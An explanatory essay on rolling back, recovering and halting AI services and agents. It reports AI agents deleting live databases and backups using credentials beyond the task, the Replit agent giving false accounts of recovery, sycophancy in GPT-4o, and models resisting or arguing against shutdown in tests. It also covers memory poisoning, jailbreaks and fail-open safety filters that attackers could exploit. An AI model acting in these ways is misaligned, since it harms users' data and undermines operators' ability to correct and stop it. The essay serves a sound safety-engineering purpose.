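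The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but their comments were mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to rely on the evaluation and A/B test results.

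A larger A/B test might not have helped. People often like agreeable answers, so sycophancy can raise a model's ratings. More data of the same kind could have made OpenAI more confident in the release.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days, and recognising the problem took longer than reversing it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but the company did not estimate how many of them received harmful answers.

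OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. Some volunteers would be able to try certain versions early. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it said it would announce even small changes in future.

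### Three changes to Claude Code

OpenAI at least knew which release to suspect, whereas Anthropic made three separate changes that affected its coding tool, Claude Code, in March and April 2026. The changes did not affect the model's weights or the API, so pinning the model's name would not have protected the tool's users.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
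| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

In the first change, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the tool appeared frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse answers and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users could raise the setting, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the option more visible. Anthropic reversed the change after users made clear that they preferred better answers to faster ones. No rollback system could have triggered that reversal automatically, because the change worked as Anthropic intended.

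The second change was meant to reduce computation when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The tool was supposed to discard Claude's older reasoning once, then keep new reasoning as usual. Because of a bug, it kept discarding all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made earlier choices, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also kept the service from reusing cached work, which probably explains why users hit their usage limits sooner.

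Reviewers, automated tests and Anthropic's own staff all missed this bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. When they later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and enough of the code around it, it found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change was a prompt instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the limits immediately.

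As in 2025, the changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reported that Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. InfoQ noted that Anthropic's account did not verify all of her claims, though the symptoms fit the three causes.

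Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model with a broad set of evaluations. Changes that might make answers worse also get a longer trial period and a gradual rollout. More of its staff will use the exact public build, since people who test a different build can miss faults in the public one.

### Better on average, worse for some

A new version can also score higher overall while failing at tasks that the old one handled well. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The average score hides negative flips whenever improvements elsewhere outnumber them.

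Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured this in three OpenAI models. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, to separate real changes from chance variation. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. When they randomly shuffled the answers between models, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes.

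On IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, the average score rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did reliably better on 34 of the 300 prompts and reliably worse on 25. A customer whose work resembled those 25 would have received worse service after the upgrade, despite the higher average. These shares probably overstate the changes on ordinary work, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had room to improve or decline.

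Asking each question only once would have missed many of these changes. The study found 202 reliable declines across all its comparisons, but only 87 of them appeared as a change from right to wrong in one randomly chosen pair of answers per question. Another 88 right-to-wrong changes appeared on questions that had not reliably declined.

The size of a measured decline also depends on the scoring method. The IFBench score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points under scoring that ignored small differences in format. A person might not notice such differences, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

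*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals available while a model runs and found none that universally predicted which answers would get worse after an update. Customers therefore have to test the tasks they care about. Rolling back also makes some answers worse. Returning from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would fix the answers to the 25 prompts that had become worse but lose the gains on the 34 that had improved.

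### Keeping the old version ready

Storing old weights is cheap, but serving them takes accelerators. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. But stored weights are only a cold standby, and they need compatible software to run.

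Providers therefore retire old models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the old model fail. On 23 November 2026 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027. A customer that finds a serious fault in February in the model that replaced Opus 4.5 will have to go back to another model.

Many customers don't switch models during the notice period. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied public code changes that moved applications off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, typically more than a month after it. People who reviewed a sample classified 40% of the late changes as repairs to a live service and 45% as planned work with no reported breakage. Even if nothing breaks, a team that switches after the shutdown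 can't compare the old and new models on live traffic or return to the old one.

In about 8% of the genuine moves that reviewers examined, the application had also concealed the failure by turning the error into something that looked normal, such as an apology or an empty result. One program that identified dog breeds always answered "Golden Retriever". Longer notice seems to help. About 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models came after shutdown, compared with about one in seven for an OpenAI interface that had a year's notice. That interface required customers to rewrite more of their code, which may also have led them to plan ahead.

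Restoring an old version can bring back security flaws. Google points out that software updates include security patches, which a rollback can undo. Chauvin and colleagues note that providers may also modify a model in response to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards. Restoring the earlier weights could make those jailbreaks work again. An operator could keep the newest filters in front of the old model, but would need to test them together before an emergency.

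Users may also object to losing a version they like. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a user who said the older model had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o. When OpenAI (2026) announced the model's final removal from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The removal took place on 13 February 2026. Users' attachment can make a harmful version harder to withdraw, especially if the fault is part of what they like about it.

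The model itself might resist replacement. In fictional test scenarios described by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence and strongly preferred to do so ethically, but behaved in concerning ways when it had no other options. Although the tests involved no real rollback, they are a reason to keep the controls for withdrawing a model out of that model's reach.

Developers also adapt prompts and software to the new version. Anthropic spent weeks tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7, and the word limits it added to make that model less verbose also made Opus 4.6 worse. It now tells its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the intended model. Request settings can cause similar problems for customers. From October 2026, a new version of Anthropic's API rejects "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are. A customer that has moved to that version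 and wants its old model back may also have to restore the earlier API version, or the old model will run without the setting its prompts were written for.

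## What can be restored after an AI agent has acted?

An AI agent can use its tools to delete files, pay invoices and send messages. Rolling back the model changes what it will do next but doesn't undo these actions, and neither does restarting a crashed agent from the same weights. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, points out that such effects often can't be reversed because the agent doesn't own the systems in which they occur.

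Engineers can use three older ideas from database work to recover from a crash. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a job's state that software can resume from. For an agent, that state is the conversation so far, its files and its place in the task. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a booking to two guests is idempotent, but adding a guest is not. A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a payment.

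Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply a pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987, called a saga. Engineers split a long job into steps T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and pair each with a compensating transaction C₁, C₂, C₃. If the third step fails, the software runs

T₁, T₂, (T₃ fails), C₂, C₁

A saga undoes completed steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Unlike a database rollback, it doesn't hide the intermediate states from others. If the agent books a hotel's last room and then cancels it, the hotel may have turned away another guest in between.

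### A trip paid for twice

Suppose a travel company's AI agent arranges a trip to Berlin for a client. It writes an itinerary, books a hotel, pays €1,000, emails the client and then crashes.

| Step | What recovery can do | What remains afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write the itinerary to a file | Reverse it by restoring the old file | Nothing |
| Book the hotel | Offset it by cancelling | Perhaps a cancellation fee |
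| Pay €1,000 | Offset it with a refund | Two entries in the accounts, and a delay |
| Email the client | Neither, though the agent can send a correction | The client may already have acted on the email |

The last checkpoint dates from just before the payment. When the agent resumes from it, its records show a hotel booking and no payment, so it pays another €1,000 and sends the email again. More frequent checkpoints make this less likely but can't rule it out. If the software crashes between recording the payment and sending it, the hotel never gets its money, but if it sends the payment first and crashes before recording it, the hotel gets paid twice.

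The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique code that the software creates and saves before it sends the payment. After a crash, the software sends the same code again, and the payment service recognises it and returns the original receipt without charging again.

Using a code to identify repeated requests is less reliable with an agent, because a model writes each request afresh and may attach a new code after a restart. The payment service would then treat the repeated request as a new payment. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a program that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a second model compares each new request with the log, ignoring details that normally change, such as request numbers and times, and checking those that show the intent, such as the amount and the recipient. If the requests match, the program returns the recorded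 reply and doesn't pay again. If the recipient has changed, it blocks the request until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of the task.

The program also checks for credentials that the agent has already used. A checkpoint from before the payment may contain a manager's one-time approval, and restoring the checkpoint would bring that approval back. The comparison relies on a model's judgement, so it can be wrong. For example, if the client wants a second room at the same price, the model could mistake the second payment for a repeat of the first.

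### Systems that give agents an undo

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting an agent act first and having a person check the result, since results are often easier to judge than the code that produces them. This is safe only if the person can reverse the action. GoEX offers two ways to reverse a database change. It can hold the change open until the person approves it, which guarantees reversal but may keep other users waiting. Or it can have the model write a reversing command along with the original, then test both on a small imitation of the database. This avoids the wait, but the reversal may behave unexpectedly on the real data. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending email, GoEX limits the agent's permissions instead. The paper presents a design and does not measure how well it works.

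SagaLLM adds compensating transactions and keeps a record of completed actions outside the model. To show why that record matters, Chang and Geng tested four ordinary models on planning problems. In one problem, Pat has to collect friends from an airport before a wedding, and a 1 pm traffic alert triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had Pat setting out for the airport at about 1 pm, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that loses track of its own actions can't compensate for them. The experiment is better evidence that this problem exists than that SagaLLM solves it, because Chang and Geng compared individual schedules without reporting success rates, and one of the ordinary models, GPT-o1, also found a workable plan.

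*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that holds risky actions back so that fewer need undoing. It makes an agent's file changes in a shadow copy, puts its outgoing messages in an outbox, and releases both only after checking the task as a whole. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks harmless, but together they could leak the key.

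The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden action. An unprotected agent carried out all 45 actions. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but the team built the workflows around the kinds of risk it targets, so the result doesn't show how it would handle unforeseen risks.

After a crash, Cordon resends a message or payment that had already left the outbox only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it records the case for audit or compensation. In five tests in which an agent took a bad step and Cordon rolled it back, all 15 checks on the resumed work passed. An outbox can't help with every action, though. For example, the agent has to send the email if it needs the client's answer before it can continue.

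*Planarian* (2026) combines snapshots of an agent's own files with compensating actions for outside services. It runs these actions in reverse order, as a saga does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several such systems and concludes that none removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached an outside service. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

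### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work. According to his posts, reproduced by LatestLY, it also said it had destroyed every version of the database. Both statements were wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data, which he might have given up on if he had believed the agent. An operator should therefore check the backups directly, because a model that has just made a serious mistake may also be wrong about how to repair it.

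Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so an agent working on a test version could not reach customers' data. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

A similar deletion is unusually well documented because both PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and its hosting company published accounts. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates it to 24 April 2026. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

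Railway, the hosting company, explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) that the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that deleting a storage volume was a reasonable step. It found an access token on the user's machine that covered the whole account, far more than the work required. Deleting the volume through Railway's website would have left 48 hours to reverse the decision, but the agent used an older API route that deleted it immediately.

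TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reported that PocketOS began to rebuild its records by hand. Railway later recovered all the data. It keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not customers ask for them, but after the deletion the backups looked unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway now also delays deletions made through the API by 48 hours, including deletions of backups.

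These cases suggest three precautions for an operator that gives an agent access to live systems:

- Keep backups where the agent's credentials don't work, since a copy on the same volume can disappear with the original.
- Delay permanent deletion, and don't let the agent shorten the delay.
- Give the agent its own credentials, limited to the task, and keep broader ones off the machine it uses.

The right delay depends on how quickly someone will notice the mistake. Suppose the time until someone notices varies at random around an average of m hours, following an exponential distribution. The chance that someone notices within 48 hours is then

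1 − e^(−48/m)

If people notice a missing database after a day on average, a 48-hour deletion delay is long enough in 86% of cases. If an agent deletes old tax records that nobody looks at for two weeks on average, the same delay is long enough in 13% of cases. Important records therefore need dated backups that are kept much longer than the deletion delay.

### A bad instruction that survives a restart

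An agent's mistake can also come from its own memory. Many agents store notes for later sessions in a file or database, without changing the model's weights. When a new session begins, software finds the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt.

Suppose an agent reads a fraudulent email saying that a supplier has changed its bank account, and saves the new account number in a note. Restarting the agent clears the current conversation but not the note, so the next session may use the wrong account again. Moving the agent to another region doesn't help if the operator copies the notes there, and a replacement model will read the same notes. Even deliberately halting the agent only postpones the problem unless someone deletes the false note before the restart.

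The operator could restore a copy of the memory from before the email arrived, but that would also remove every useful note written since then. Deleting only the bad note would keep the others, but the agent may already have copied the account number into a summary or paid money into the account. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking each outside effect to the stored records that led to it. The operator can then follow the links from the bad note to a limited list of payments and messages that may need compensation. Cordon records similar links between an agent's sources, summaries and actions.

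Some recovery systems deliberately preserve part of the agent's memory. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a method that returns an agent's conversation and working environment to an earlier checkpoint but keeps information from the failed attempt. This can stop the agent from repeating a mistake, but a false conclusion could also survive the rollback, so the operator needs to be able to inspect and delete what the method keeps.

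### Agents that repair other systems

Companies also use AI agents to diagnose and repair failures in ordinary computer systems. These agents need permission to restart servers and change settings, so a mistaken repair can turn a small incident into a large one.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a repair agent that can undo its own work. Before each attempt, it records the state of the system and calculates a severity score:

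Severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of trouble counts. The agent then runs at most 20 commands and calculates the score again. If the score has risen or the system has crashed, a separate part of the software reverses the commands, starting with the latest. STRATUS refuses commands it can't reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

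In tests with GPT-4o on 13 simulated failures, STRATUS fixed nine when it could undo a failed attempt before trying again, three when it could retry without undoing, and two when it had only one attempt. On another benchmark it fixed nine of 18 failures, but eight of those fixes involved restarting parts of the system, which worked because the simulated faults disappeared after a restart. A restart usually wouldn't fix a wrong setting or a broken disk.

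The design guarantees that the severity score will be no higher after an attempt than before it, provided every undo works exactly. Users may still get worse service during the attempt. In one of the paper's examples, the score rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9. The score is based only on alerts, broken commitments and unhealthy machines, so it misses silent model failures. A repair that made a chat model give worse medical advice could therefore pass.

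*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 90 problems in a live simulated cloud system. Each agent had to identify the cause of a failure and then fix it. The table gives results without added disturbances, and newer models have since overtaken the ones shown. "Both" means the agent diagnosed the failure correctly and fixed it in the same run.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful fix | Both | Both, on 13 new kinds of problem |
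| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 28.2% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 15.4% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 10.3% |

The last column covers kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked, including hardware faults and the self-sustaining overloads described earlier. When the researchers made a disk return occasional errors, STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application in every run and never suggested checking the disk. In the overload problems, no agent identified both of the conditions that together caused the failure. The column's scores are rough because they come from only 13 problems with three runs each. Claude Code's score there rose to 48.7% when the researchers added unrelated disturbances, which should have made the task harder.

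When agents misdiagnosed a failure, they still fixed it in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and conditions. Some recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy, while others kept trying until something worked. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 needed an average of 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. This trial and error is much safer when the agent can undo each failed attempt.

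Several companies already use such agents on real incidents. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) lists one called XiHe, which helped with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find a cause by 25.8%. Another, DualLane, had a 7.1% rate of agent-caused errors after more than a year of use. All of these reports came from the companies that built the agents, and nobody has independently replicated the results. If an AI company's repair agent runs on a model from the company's own public service, an outage there will disable the agent just when engineers need it.

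Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about whether one of Amazon's AI tools caused an outage in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper reported that engineers had let the coding tool Kiro make changes without oversight, causing a 13-hour outage. The newspaper counted at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools. The Stack quoted a senior employee who had told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

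Amazon replied that the cause was user error, because an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended. It said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about the disruption. It called the report of a second outage affecting AWS "entirely false".

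The two accounts of the December outage are partly compatible. In both, the permissions were too broad, and Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But its reply did not describe what Kiro did, so outsiders can't judge whether a competent engineer would have chosen to delete the system. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage in either case.

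## When should an AI service stop instead of recovering?

The methods described so far are all meant to get a service running again. If the service is doing harm, a quick recovery prolongs the harm, so the operator needs to stop the service and keep it stopped.

### Reliable but unsafe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability is the probability that a system meets its stated requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which she defines as unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while releasing poison into the neighbourhood. A fail-safe system can be unreliable but safe. The railway signals around Gothenburg turn red when two control programs disagree. Frequent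 disagreements would delay many trains, but the signals would still prevent collisions.

Accidents can also happen when every part works as specified. Investigators attributed the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to brief false signals from its landing legs as they unfolded during the descent. Such signals were normal, but the programmers worked from a specification in which they meant that the spacecraft had landed. The software therefore shut down the engines too early, and the lander crashed. Failover would not have helped, because a standby computer with the same software would also have shut down the engines.

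Leveson distinguishes a system's requirements, which come from its purpose, from constraints on how it may fulfil that purpose. A chemical plant has to make chemicals without poisoning anyone, and a chat service has to answer questions without helping anyone build a weapon. An availability target covers only the requirement, so a service can meet its target every month while violating the constraint.

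*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) ranks redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safer. In one of its examples, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature at the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The paper favors removing hazards or simplifying the design. For an AI agent, that could mean withholding permission to delete backups instead of adding a program to monitor how the agent uses that permission. Redundancy is more useful where an outage is itself dangerous, as on an emergency phone line.

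### Systems that can't simply go silent

A fail-safe system goes to a harmless state when it fails, while a fail-operational one keeps working. Most chatbots can fail safe by stopping, because their users lose little more than time. A program that ranks hospital patients by urgency can stop safely only if nurses are ready to take over. Switching off all the traffic lights in a city would cause crashes. Stopping a vehicle can also do harm, as Waymo's stalled taxis did in the San Francisco blackout.

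The safe state can also depend on the situation. In one of Leveson's examples, automatic train doors must stay closed unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a compromise for robots that a language model controls. A gate checks every action against the robot's authorised mission and rejects it if the mission has expired, information is missing or the checking program fails. But a robot that rejected every action might keep pressing on someone's arm. The design therefore authorises a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or calling a person. These actions have their own narrow rules, and the model's other commands must stay blocked even if the gate crashes.

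Operators also have to decide how sure they must be of a fault before they stop a system. Suppose an alarm has a probability q of being right. A real fault would harm a share h of users if the system kept running, and stopping would harm a share s. If the two harms are equally serious, stopping does less harm on average when

q > s/h

The table applies this rule to three invented cases.

| System | Harmed by a fault | Harmed by stopping | Stop if the alarm is more likely right than |
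| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Hospital system, staff unprepared | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | 20% |
| Hospital system, staff trained to take over | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 2% |

The hospital with trained staff can act on much weaker evidence. Preparing a stand-in therefore makes a system safer even if the operator never uses the stand-in for an ordinary outage.

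### When a safety filter breaks

A chat service's filter for dangerous requests can crash while the model behind it works normally. If the filter fails open, requests go to the model unchecked. If it fails closed, the service refuses every request until the filter is working again. Engineers have to choose between these in advance because the software has to act within a fraction of a second.

An availability target gives developers an incentive to let a filter fail open, so that the service keeps answering without it when it is down. If the model and the filter are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, a service that stops answering whenever its filter is down is available 99.8% of the time. It is down for about 17.5 hours a year, twice what a 99.9% target allows, and the developers may have to stop releasing new features. If the filter fails open, the service meets the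 target because unfiltered answers count as successes. An operator can remove this incentive by counting them as failures.

The effects of each choice depend on the traffic. Suppose the service receives 10 million requests a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and a working filter catches 90% of the harmful ones. Suppose also that 3.65 million requests a year arrive while the filter is down. Failing open lets through about 3,300 harmful requests a year that the filter would have caught. Failing closed stops those requests, but it also refuses about 1,100 harmless requests for each of them. Because the filter misses about 365,000 harmful requests a year even while it is working, failing open increases the number that get through by only about 1%.

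On these figures, failing open looks reasonable for a filter that catches insults, but much worse for one that catches requests for help with biological weapons, because a single successful request could do enormous harm. The calculation also assumes that harmful requests arrive at random, but attackers could wait for an outage or try to cause one by overloading the filter.

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the filter on its Azure OpenAI service fails open, meaning that requests still complete without filtering if the filter is down or takes too long. The reply has the normal status code, 200, and includes an error message that the content was not filtered. Microsoft advises customers to check for this message. A customer whose software doesn't check will unknowingly show users unfiltered answers, and a malicious customer can use the message to find out when the filter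 is off. Microsoft separately monitors the service for misuse, which may catch some of this later.

After an outage in June 2025, Google promised to isolate the functions of Service Control, a system that checks requests to its cloud, and to make them fail open. According to Google's report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced, the cloud could then serve requests even if a check failed. Failing open does little harm if the check only enforces a usage limit, but it would be dangerous for a check that keeps strangers out of private data.

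*Countermind* (2025), a proposed security system for language models, blocks requests by default when one of its parts fails. Programmers may unintentionally make a system fail open, meaning that it allows requests when a part fails. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 open-source agent systems and found that 30 continued with a default after some invalid replies or errors. One was Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool, which has an optional safety check that asks a model whether an action complies with a security policy. If the check itself failed, the program treated the action as approved. Two later safeguards would have blocked the action after an error, but the check had already turned the error into an approval. Most of the 146 such defaults that Weng and colleagues found were less serious. Correcting the default would have hindered an attack they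 judged technically feasible in only one case.

Operators have alternatives to making the whole service fail open or closed. They can run a spare filter, or use separate filters so that the one for weapons fails closed and the one for insults fails open. They can also send all requests to a weaker model while the filter is down, much as Anthropic does with individual requests that its filters flag, but the weaker model then needs enough accelerators for the full load.

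None of these arrangements helps if the filter keeps running but approves everything. The operator can detect this by including known harmful requests in the probes and treating an approval as a failure.

### Software that undoes a shutdown

Suppose an operator learns that its chat model has begun to give dangerous medical advice and stops the program that runs it. Software called a supervisor detects that the program has ended and restarts it within seconds. If the operator turns off the servers instead, the health checks fail and the failover system sends users to another region that runs the same model. Interrupted agents may resume there from their last checkpoints. If the operator turns off that region too, customers' gateways may switch to another company that hosts the same weights.

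Automated recovery can restart a service that was stopped on purpose, even when every program is working as intended, because a health check can't distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash. OpenAI had a related problem in July 2026, when an automated deployment reapplied a configuration that engineers had rolled back. A circuit breaker wouldn't solve the problem either, because a model that gives dangerous advice promptly will pass the breaker's trial requests.

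Operators could resolve this conflict by giving the recovery software a separate "halted" state, which it must treat differently from a failure.

| | Failed | Halted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What sets it | A health check | An authorised person, or an automatic trigger for a known danger |
| What recovery software does | Restarts the program or moves the work | Keeps that version off in every region and uses only an approved stand-in |
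| What ends it | A run of successful checks | Human approval after a review |

To halt a model, someone adds its exact version and the reason for halting it to a record shared by all regions. Supervisors, deployment tools and failover systems must check this record before they start a model or send it traffic. An agent's saved tasks also stay paused so that another worker doesn't pick them up.

A server that has lost contact with the record might miss the halt. To prevent this, the operator can give each server a permit that expires unless the server keeps renewing it. This arrangement fails closed, so a long outage of the permit system would stop a healthy service. If such outages last five minutes on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, the chance that one outlasts a permit of L minutes is

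e^(−L/5)

With ten-minute permits, about one outage in seven would stop the service. With 30-minute permits, only one in 400 would, but a server cut off from the record could keep running a model for up to half an hour after it was halted.

People other than the managers responsible for the model's availability and revenue should also be able to halt it, since those managers have reasons to wait. A safety engineer on duty could halt it alone, while restarting it could require two people, at least one from outside the team that runs it. False alarms would cause some unnecessary outages. An intruder with the power to halt the model could also shut down the service, so the operator needs to protect that power and log its use. Some models have tried to avoid shutdown in tests, so neither the model nor an agent built on it should be able to clear a halt.

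The controls also have to work during an outage. OpenAI's failed in December 2024 because its telemetry program overloaded them. Google's status page went down during the company's June 2025 outage, which delayed its first public report by about an hour.

When a company halts a model, it can't control whether a customer's software falls back to another provider. The company can return an error that identifies the model as withdrawn and lists approved replacements, so that the software doesn't treat the withdrawal as an ordinary outage. Even then, the customer may choose a less safe model.

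### Smaller steps than a shutdown

Many problems require less than a full halt. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five kinds of restriction that a developer can place on a model after release. Developers can combine these restrictions and trigger them by hand or automatically.

| Correction | Examples | Likely effect on users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User restrictions | Block people who misuse the model, or serve only approved customers | Some people lose access |
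| Frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts or automated actions per hour | Agents and heavy users slow down |
| Capability restrictions | Filter answers, shorten the permitted input or limit autonomy | Some functions disappear |
| Use restrictions | Ban high-stakes uses, or prevent the model from browsing the web | Some applications stop working |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it or bar its return until an independent review | Every application must switch or stop |

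O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers for failures that spread too fast for people to stop, like the emergency shutdowns that nuclear reactors and stock exchanges already have. They recommend manual triggers for cases that monitoring misses or that need careful thought.

Two invented scenarios show how a company might choose between restricting a model and withdrawing it. In the first, a company raises the number of prompts that users may send per hour, which makes long-running agents practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that some agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it has approved in advance. In the second, attackers use a leaked model to find prompts that defeat another company's filters, and that company's model gives out information about biological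 weapons. The company considers keeping approved customers connected, but attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

The main objection is that withdrawing a model does more harm as people come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on them. Removing a model that hospitals or power companies use could lead to deaths. The developer would also lose customers to competitors, including less careful ones. O'Brien and colleagues fear that companies will therefore become less willing to withdraw models.

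They suggest that developers prepare fallbacks for customers and reserve the right in contracts to restrict a model. They also want regulators and industry bodies to help, so that the most cautious company doesn't bear all the cost. These measures reduce the harm from a withdrawal, but they don't remove the developer's reasons to delay one. They also depend on the developer controlling access, so they help little with models whose weights anyone can download.

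### The withdrawal of June 2026

A real withdrawal followed on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. The directive required the company to cut off all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5.

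The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reported the company's objection that applying this standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

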